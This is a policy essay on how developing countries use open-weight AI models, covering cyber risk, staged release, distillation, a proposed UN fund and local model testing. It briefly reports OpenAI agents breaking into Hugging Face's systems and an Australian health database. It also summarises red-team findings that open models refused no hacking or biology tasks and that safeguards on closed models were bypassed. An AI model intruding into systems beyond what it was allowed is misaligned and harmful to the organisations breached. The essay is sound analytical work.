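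Most people in developing countries will therefore use large open models through a company that hosts them. They lose some privacy, but if one host cuts them off, they can switch to another that runs the same weights. Their savings over closed models vary. A test that used 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 on two closed Anthropic models and would have cost an estimated $46 on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Tunguz found in July that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

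Small models may matter more to a clinic or school. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. If that still holds, a clinic with one good computer and steady electricity can run a model about as capable as last year's best.

### How far open models have spread

According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing models, reported in the spring that Chinese models accounted for 41% of its downloads over the past year. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in the six months to August 2026, while Google's models had 418 million and Meta's had 227 million that year.

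The number of downloads is not a measure of how many people use a model, because an automated system may download the same file thousands of times and a single download can serve a whole country. Most downloads also have little to do with frontier AI. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and no model released in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

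Capacity puts DeepSeek's use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributes DeepSeek's spread to its permissive licence and free chatbot, and in Africa also to promotion and partnerships with firms such as Huawei. But chatbot users rely on a hosted service, so the African figures overstate how much independence open weights have brought.

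Uptake in South-East Asia is uneven. A Singapore company founder estimated in The Wire China that about half of the country's AI developers test both Chinese and Western models. A Jakarta think tank estimates that fewer than 10% of Indonesian technology companies use AI at all. A researcher who worked with students at ten Indonesian universities found that none used Qwen or DeepSeek daily and most relied on ChatGPT.

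There are fewer comparable figures for South Asia, and developers there do not always choose Chinese models. The Indian company Sarvam built a 2025 model for Indian languages on an open model from the French company Mistral.

Developers mostly give practical reasons for their choices. A Jakarta analyst told The Wire China that Indonesian developers consider Anthropic's Claude better but "will always pick the cheapest one". A Malaysian specialist wanted the largest model available and found no Western open model that matched the Chinese ones. The head of the Malaysian company YTL AI Labs valued open models because he could control them.

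Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that African developers choose Chinese AI for what it offers, not because it is Chinese. A developer in Uganda built Sunflower, a model for local languages, on China's Qwen 3 but later turned to Google's Gemma. The smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train but need less compute, fit on phones and handle speech, which helps people who cannot read well.

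A model adapted from a foreign one can retain its developer's political bias. NurAI, a Malaysian model developed with DeepSeek for Muslim users, answers questions about the Uyghurs in line with the Chinese government's justifications for its treatment of them, according to The Wire China. A government that has the weights can test for such answers and try to retrain the model to change them, which it could not do with a closed model.

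### How long a capability stays restricted

According to Epoch AI's 2026 estimates, the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months overall and by six to seven months in cyber skills. The Decoder reports a separate cyber estimate of 5.7 months.

These averages hide a lot of uncertainty. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. A closed model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had passed that score five months earlier, and three days after Kimi K2.6's release, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2. But the margins of error on the scores for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap.

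AISI found different lags for different kinds of hacking. On short exercises, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older, though AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it used few simulations.

The lag gives only a rough idea of when a restricted ability will become public. It implied that an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos by early November, but AISI warns that its measurements do not show whether open models can repeat Mythos's unusually large jump. The ability would also become public as soon as any one company published such a model.

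Defenders can use the lag between the closed model and its open version to repair their systems. If the lag is *L* months, and a country gets access to the closed model after *a* months and needs *f* months for repairs, it has *L − a − f* months to spare. With a lag of 6.5 months, a bank that gets access immediately and needs three months for repairs finishes 3.5 months before the open version comes out. If it gets access after five months, it finishes 1.5 months too late. A country that has to wait for the open version starts its repairs on the day attackers get the model.

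### Whether another open model adds danger

Defenders of open models argue that a release should be judged by the risk it adds beyond what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this test in 2024. Applying it means estimating how dangerous a threat would be without the open model, how well existing defences cope, and how much worse the model makes things. If a fraudster can already write convincing messages with last year's model, this year's adds little risk. Kapoor and his colleagues found too little research to measure the added risk for most kinds of misuse.

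The test is sensible for a single release but can understate the risk added by a series of them. Suppose each new model raises the expected harm from misuse by 5% over the models already available, and everyone considers 5% acceptable. After 12 such releases, the expected harm is about 80% higher, although nobody approved an increase of that size. A regulator would need to compare each model with a fixed starting point as well as with the models already available.

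The same reasoning applies to the benefit of each release. A clinic that already has a good open model for checking diagnoses gains only as much as the next one improves on it. For many uses in health and education, a country could skip a dangerous release without losing much.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led a review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. The report recognises that open weights particularly help researchers and people with few resources, but it finds that safeguards on open models are easier to remove and misuse is harder to trace.

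Recent tests suggest that some leading open models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or potentially harmful biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of recent open models.

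Closed models have weaknesses too. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can fix these weaknesses for every user, but only after someone has exploited them.

These tests measure what a model will do when asked, not how many people it has harmed. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Models have become much better at hacking since then, and each attack in Epoch AI's Firefox test cost roughly $1,000, which even a small criminal group could afford.

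### Releasing models in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose a middle course in a report dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026. Government AI safety institutes would agree on tests and danger thresholds for particular threats, with help from specialists in fields such as biology. Developers would then run the tests before publishing a model. Models that passed could be open to everyone, and most existing ones could probably stay open.

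If a model exceeded a threshold but still had clear scientific value, developers would let only approved researchers download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already screen researchers this way. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment, or "sandbox", without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

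Staged release would let developing states keep much of what they use today, since translation models and small assistants should pass. But the middle stage could repeat the unfairness of the Mythos programme. A researcher in Dhaka may have the skills to use the weights safely but lack the credentials or secure computers that a reviewer expects. Secure regional facilities and reviewers from developing countries would help.

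The scheme also fails if one capable developer ignores it. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged its closed Opus 4 model risky enough to require special precautions, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure the dangers that worried Anthropic, so the two models may not have been equally risky, but without common tests nobody outside the companies could tell whether they were.

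The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Governments have not filled the gap. It reports that a voluntary American scheme for reviewing models' cyber risks does not cover open models, and a Stanford researcher it cites thinks China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Researchers are trying to make safeguards resist tampering and to erase dangerous knowledge from models, but Özcan and colleagues describe these methods as early-stage.

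### Countries with weak defences

Free models are most valuable to countries that cannot afford the alternatives, and these countries are often the least able to withstand attacks. Whether they gain overall depends largely on whether they can use the models to improve their defences. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country faces 2,000 serious cyberattacks a year and a new open model raises this to 3,000.

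| Illustrative case | Attacks a year | Share stopped | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly defended country before the release | 2,000 | 90% | 200 |
| Same country after the release, defences unchanged | 3,000 | 90% | 300 |
| Same country, using the model to repair its systems | 3,000 | 95% | 150 |
| Well-defended country before the release | 2,000 | 99% | 20 |
| Well-defended country after the release, defences unchanged | 3,000 | 99% | 30 |

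The weakly defended country suffers 100 more successful attacks if its defences do not improve, while the well-defended country suffers only 10 more. The weakly defended country will suffer fewer successful attacks than before if it can stop more than about 93% of the new total, though the model's other benefits could justify a somewhat lower rate.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Delangue's argument fits a software company with many engineers, but most hospitals and ministries in poor countries are closer to the case Papadatos describes,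 at least until someone pays for staff to install fixes.

Open models offer less help against biological threats. A model might help health officials notice an outbreak earlier, but it cannot supply the vaccines, laboratories or hospital beds that a country lacks. Poor countries therefore have more reason than rich ones to support withholding the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities.

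Ghana adds almost nothing to the danger by downloading Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3, since criminals can download it whatever Ghana does. The added danger comes from Z.ai's decision to publish the model, in which Ghana had no say. Ghana can therefore use the model and still complain that Z.ai imposed a risk on it, just as it can complain about an American laboratory. It would be harder for Ghana to demand that companies publish the weights of a more dangerous model, because that would also give the model to every attacker, including those who target Ghanaian banks.

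### Whether the supply will last

Developing states cannot assume that Chinese companies will keep publishing their best models. Some companies had become more restrictive by June 2026. The Wire China reported that Alibaba's latest Qwen models were closed and that MiniMax had released a model under a licence that would give it a share of especially profitable uses. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July but requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, which could raise prices for users who cannot run the model themselves.

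Compute is the more immediate problem. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre after the American rule of November 2026 restricted such rentals, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that if Moonshot loses all foreign compute, it expects to take a year or more between major models instead of six months.

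American companies are also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Business Times reports that tighter safeguards against distillation have helped to delay GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters planned by Z.ai. The company had hoped to release it in November, but the chip rule could push it into 2027.

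In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model but still supported open weights in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A slower release schedule would widen the gap between open and closed models. If a company's new model is four months behind the frontier at release and its next one arrives six months later, its best model is between four and ten months behind during that time, or seven on average. If the next one takes a year, the gap ranges from four to 16 months and averages ten. Competition would narrow the gap between open and closed models, since another company may release a model in between. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions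 are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the gap for Chinese models could be up to nine months.

A longer gap would both help and hurt developing states. Attackers would wait longer for a strong open model, which would give a bank in Accra more time to repair its systems. But a Ugandan developer would have to use older models or pay for closed ones. The chip rule may partly compensate for this if data centres in Asia that lose Chinese customers lower their prices. The rental price of a B300 chip fell 7% between the end of October and late November, though the rule may not be the cause.

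China could also cut off the supply of new models. Its government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese companies' most advanced models, according to Sharma. She argues that countries come to depend on the next release rather than on the weights they already have. Such controls would give China leverage over a ministry whose software and staff were tied to one family of Chinese models.

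Switching still seems fairly easy, as the Ugandan developer's move to Gemma shows. Companies in other countries also publish open models. The American company Thinking Machines released one with 975 billion parameters in July 2026, according to Tunguz, which partly fills the gap the Malaysian specialist noticed. A government can preserve its ability to switch by storing copies of models from several companies and keeping its local-language data in a format that works with any of them. It should also test a second model on its most important services before it has to switch.

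## Which kinds of capacity-building reduce risk?

A ministry that wants to test a second model before switching to it needs staff who know how, and many ministries have none. Training such staff seems the easiest way to meet both demands of developing states, because it helps a country use AI and protect itself. But capacity-building also includes buying a computing cluster to train a national model, which affects risk very differently from training an inspector.

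### Sorting the forms by their effect on risk

Whether capacity-building reduces risk depends largely on whether the recipient could use the help against someone else. A hospital that learns to keep good backups can recover from an attack, but it can't use the backups to attack anyone. The last column below is a judgement, since nobody has measured these effects.

| Form | Danger it can reduce | Danger it can add | Likely effect on risk |
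|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Damage from attacks | Some, if staff also learn to break into systems | Lower |
| Incident reporting | Late responses and repeated failures | A leaked report could reveal an unrepaired flaw | Lower |
| Model testing | Unsafe purchases and failures in local languages | Little, unless testers develop dangerous methods | Lower |
| Regulators and procurement staff | Unsafe products and dependence on one supplier | A government could use the powers for censorship | Lower, if courts can check the regulator |
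| Skills for use | Users' mistakes | More dependence on suppliers | Roughly neutral |
| Public compute | Dependence on foreign data centres | Grows with the size of the cluster | Neutral when small |
| National model training | Dependence on foreign models | Another frontier developer, if the project is large enough | Small for modest models, higher at the frontier |

Poor countries lag most visibly in cyber defence. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Global Issues. The Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most have no team. A new team would also help neighbouring countries, since it could warn them about an attack that was still spreading.

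Incident reporting is inexpensive, but a government can only report what it knows. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The breach had happened in June, but the government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported. A country with less capacity, such as Malawi, might never learn of a similar breach. A reporting office therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that developers notify the countries they affect.

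Regulators in developing countries can restrain foreign companies, at least within their own borders. In 2023, Kenya's government suspended Worldcoin, a project co-founded by Sam Altman that scanned people's eyes in exchange for cryptocurrency. In May 2025, the High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya, under the supervision of the data-protection regulator.

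### What the UN fund would pay for

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI in July 2025, suggesting that it start with $1 billion to $3 billion (United Nations, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, 2025). He called for $3 billion at India's AI summit in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), and in July he promised to present recommendations soon (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). In Bridgetown on 23 November, he still called the fund "proposed" (Verum Signal, *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference*, 2026). More than 16 months after the first proposal, the fund had not paid for any courses.

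Most of the money would come from voluntary gifts by governments and foundations. Guterres also suggested that technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower one. His precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France, where the scheme began, made the charge compulsory, so it is weak evidence of what companies would give voluntarily.

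The fund would help the least prepared countries reach a minimum level of skills, compute, data and models, with a national strategy and some international cooperation, over two to four years. Sharing $3 billion among 40 countries would give each $75 million, enough for a response team, a testing team and a small cluster. Guterres's list doesn't include model testing, although he expected the minimum to help officials write better rules. His emphasis had changed by November 2026, when he told the Bridgetown summit that it could strengthen every country's ability to test AI in local conditions, according to allAfrica.

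The 2025 proposal also ranks countries in five tiers of "AI maturity", with those that train their own foundation models at the top. The ranking is a reasonable description of countries' capabilities. Making the top tier every country's goal would add to the risk from AI development, but the fund would mainly move countries from the lowest tier to the next.

Other announcements are larger but vaguer. African governments resolved in 2025 to set up a $60 billion AI fund, and the United Arab Emirates promised $1 billion for AI projects in Africa that November. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began carrying out their "AI 10 Billion" initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries (Whitehead 2026, *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*). Guterres warned that several recent announcements did not name a funding source, and that 48 vulnerable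 states outside Africa might get nothing from any of them.

There are more pledges of capacity-building than reported results. The best figure in Guterres's proposal comes from a German course that teaches officials to assess algorithms and write procurement guidelines. More than 87% of its graduates had "implemented national AI strategies" within 18 months. That is useful, since 84% of the least developed countries had no strategy in 2024, but the figure does not show that these strategies made anyone safer.

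### Donors and their courses

The UN has made more progress with a network of training centres. Institutions from countries including Kenya, Ethiopia, Senegal, India, Brazil and China founded it in Geneva on 5 July 2026, and they plan to develop shared courses and open computing and data. Fudan University says that a Chinese centre based there prepared the network with Indian and Senegalese institutions and led the drafting of its rules. The centre trains officials from developing countries in AI ethics and safety governance, in addition to the 5,000 training places that Xi promised.

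In September 2024, the US State Department and eight technology companies committed more than $100 million to AI access, skills and data in developing countries. The Trump administration has focused more on selling complete American AI systems. In February 2026, it announced a "Tech Corps" that would send Peace Corps volunteers to help countries adopt them.

Donors who supply both a product and the course on how to use it have little reason to teach customers to find its faults. A Chinese trainer might not show Malaysian officials how to test Qwen for political bias, and an American trainer might not explain how to move a ministry's data to a cheaper rival. Countries can reduce this problem by taking courses from several donors, or by writing their own curriculum and asking donors to fund it.

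### Shared chips and national models

The two civil-society coalitions calling for a "CERN for AI" want a network of research centres with a central hub, open to researchers from developing countries (CADE, *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*). They argue that publishing models is not enough, because even open models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution (Lean, 2026, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*). At its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the G20 backed a more modest "AI for Africa" initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation on compute, talent and data. It does not commit any member to supplying a set number of chips. The United States boycotted the summit and then took over the G20 presidency for 2026.

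The danger from a shared cluster also depends on how much of it any one project may use. A pool of 500 H100 chips would take three weeks to two months to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow in a training run. It would take six to 17 years to perform 10²⁶, the threshold at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The pool's managers could keep every project below the treaty's limit by limiting each to ten chip-years, the equivalent of 40 chips for three months. A university could still adapt an open model to Hausa within that allocation.

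A national programme can quickly grow beyond that scale. In April 2025, for example, India's government chose the company Sarvam to build a national language model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. Running continuously, they could perform roughly 2.5 to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, at least 25 times the draft treaty's limit. A model trained with that much computation was well behind the frontier by 2026 and probably added little danger, since stronger open models were already available. But if many countries ran similar programmes, a global halt would become harder to verify.

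India's budget also suggests that little of the money for capacity-building goes to safety. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about $1.25 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. About 44% of this was for compute, and 0.2% (about $2.5 million) was for "safe and trusted AI".

### Who can test a model

Among the Group of 77, Singapore and India have AI safety institutes. Singapore designated a university research centre as its institute in 2024, and India announced one in January 2025 that divides its work among universities and other partners. Kenya helped found the international network of these institutes, though it had no comparable institute itself. India was not a founder. In December 2025 the members replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

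India's summit added some voluntary help for testers. According to South Centre, frontier companies promised to strengthen tests in different languages and cultural settings, and participating countries backed a "Trusted AI Commons" to collect tools and benchmarks. The companies report their own progress on their promise.

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, treat testing as a matter of inclusion as well as safety. They write that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, but that real inclusion means enabling them to "genuinely evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets, and access computing power". A minister who signs a declaration on safe AI gains very little if they cannot tell whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

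Their argument is persuasive about the buyer's side of the problem, but all four abilities belong to a country that uses AI, and none limits what a laboratory trains. Cai and Guan work at the Fudan centre that runs Chinese training programmes, so their definition of inclusion favours what their own institution provides, though that does not make it wrong. Their practical suggestions would help a buyer deal with Chinese suppliers as much as American ones. They want contracts that do not lock a country into one supplier, and mutual recognition of testing tools between countries. If ten countries each tested the same 20 models, they would run 200 sets of tests. If they trusted one another's results, each could test two models and check the rest only in its own languages.

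### What Kenya can and cannot test

Kenya has already done some of this work. In 2025 it took part in an exercise in which members of the international network tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. They used more than 6,000 translated prompts to check whether the models would invade people's privacy or help with crimes. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and automated graders sometimes disagreed with human ones, so a country cannot rely on automated grading alone.

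A basic safety test needs neither many people nor a national computing cluster. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen prompts without one unsafe reply, testers can be 95% confident that it would reply unsafely to no more than about 1% of similar prompts. One Kiswahili speaker, spending two minutes on each answer, could check all 300 in ten hours. Renting enough chips to run Kimi K3 for 100 hours would cost about $6,000 at November 2026 prices.

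| What Kenya might want to test | Possible now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model's answers in Kiswahili | Yes | The provider can change the model after the test |
| The same model in Dholuo or Somali | Partly | Few test sets and trained reviewers |
| A published model, with and without its safeguards | Yes, on rented chips | Skilled staff |
| A clinic assistant that the health ministry may buy | Yes | The supplier has to allow it, and patient records need protection |
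| A restricted model's ability to attack a Kenyan bank | Partly | The developer decides who gets access |
| A closed model before its release | No, unless the developer agrees | Kenya has little to offer in return |
| A model that a laboratory uses only internally | No | Kenya may not know that it exists |

Kenya is best able to detect harms that would occur locally. This is valuable because foreign testers are unlikely to notice a fraud written in Sheng, Nairobi's street slang. The UN scientific panel's November brief also recommended that countries test systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica.

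Most of the risk from development is in the bottom two rows. Britain's institute does better on these, with a budget of around £66 million a year and early access to some models, but even it relies mainly on developers' cooperation. More training for Kenyan staff would not give them access to developers' laboratories.

### Whether safety work pays for itself

Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety spending helps poorer countries adopt AI, and they give several reasons. Technology works better when someone has checked it against local conditions. They cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. People also adopt what they trust, as Kenyans did with the mobile-money service M-PESA, and investors prefer countries with predictable rules. Safety expertise also gives a country more influence when others write the international rules.

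The examples support the conclusion less firmly than Wiaterek and colleagues suggest. Corruption and the fall of the Marcos government contributed heavily to Bataan's failure. M-PESA did keep customers' money in trust accounts, but it started in 2007 with only a letter of no objection from the central bank, years before Kenya had a full law on mobile payments. Light early supervision, which is closer to what critics of regulation recommend, helped it grow.

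Their argument from avoided losses is better, though one of their figures must be wrong. They put the cost of cybercrime to African countries in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion. Africa's GDP was about $2.7 trillion that year, so $4.12 billion is less than 0.2% of it. Their other example is more useful. In 2022 criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies, at a cost of around 2.4% of annual GDP, or roughly $1.7 billion. Better defences costing $10 million a year would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.6 percentage points.

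Model testing is harder to justify this way, because nobody knows how much harm it prevents and the money has other uses. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that saving a life with malaria nets costs roughly $5,000. If a testing team cost $2 million a year, the same money could save about 400 lives a year. A country facing this choice should probably secure its hospitals' computers first, share a testing team with its neighbours, and ask donors for money that would not otherwise go to health.

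A capacity-building programme also has to keep the people it trains. If a team of eight loses a quarter of its members each year and cannot replace them, only three or four remain after three years. Guterres suggests incentives for graduates to stay and ways for experts abroad to help their home countries. A Kenyan who emigrates to join a laboratory's safety team may still protect Kenyans, but one who has learned to train large models may instead speed up the AI race.

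### When a foreign developer ignores the result

If a Kenyan team found a model unsafe, the developer could still sell it elsewhere and train the next one. Binding international tests look unlikely for now. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Xinhua reports that Guterres wants governments to develop a risk framework within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, but Gill says it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

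A test has more force when the country that runs it can refuse to buy. French President Emmanuel Macron similarly argued in Bridgetown that companies should have to accept safety principles before they get access to markets, according to allAfrica. Kenya alone is a small customer, but a regional bloc could have more leverage. Caribbean governments have already agreed to set up a commission to advise on a common approach to AI.

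The members of such a bloc could put the same conditions in all their public contracts. A supplier would have to report incidents within days, give notice before cutting off service and let members test each major update. Members could also ask for the results of safety tests on models that the supplier uses only internally. The supplier might refuse, particularly if the contracts were small. But procurement officers who know which tests to ask for can at least make the request, and they can buy from a competitor that agrees to it.
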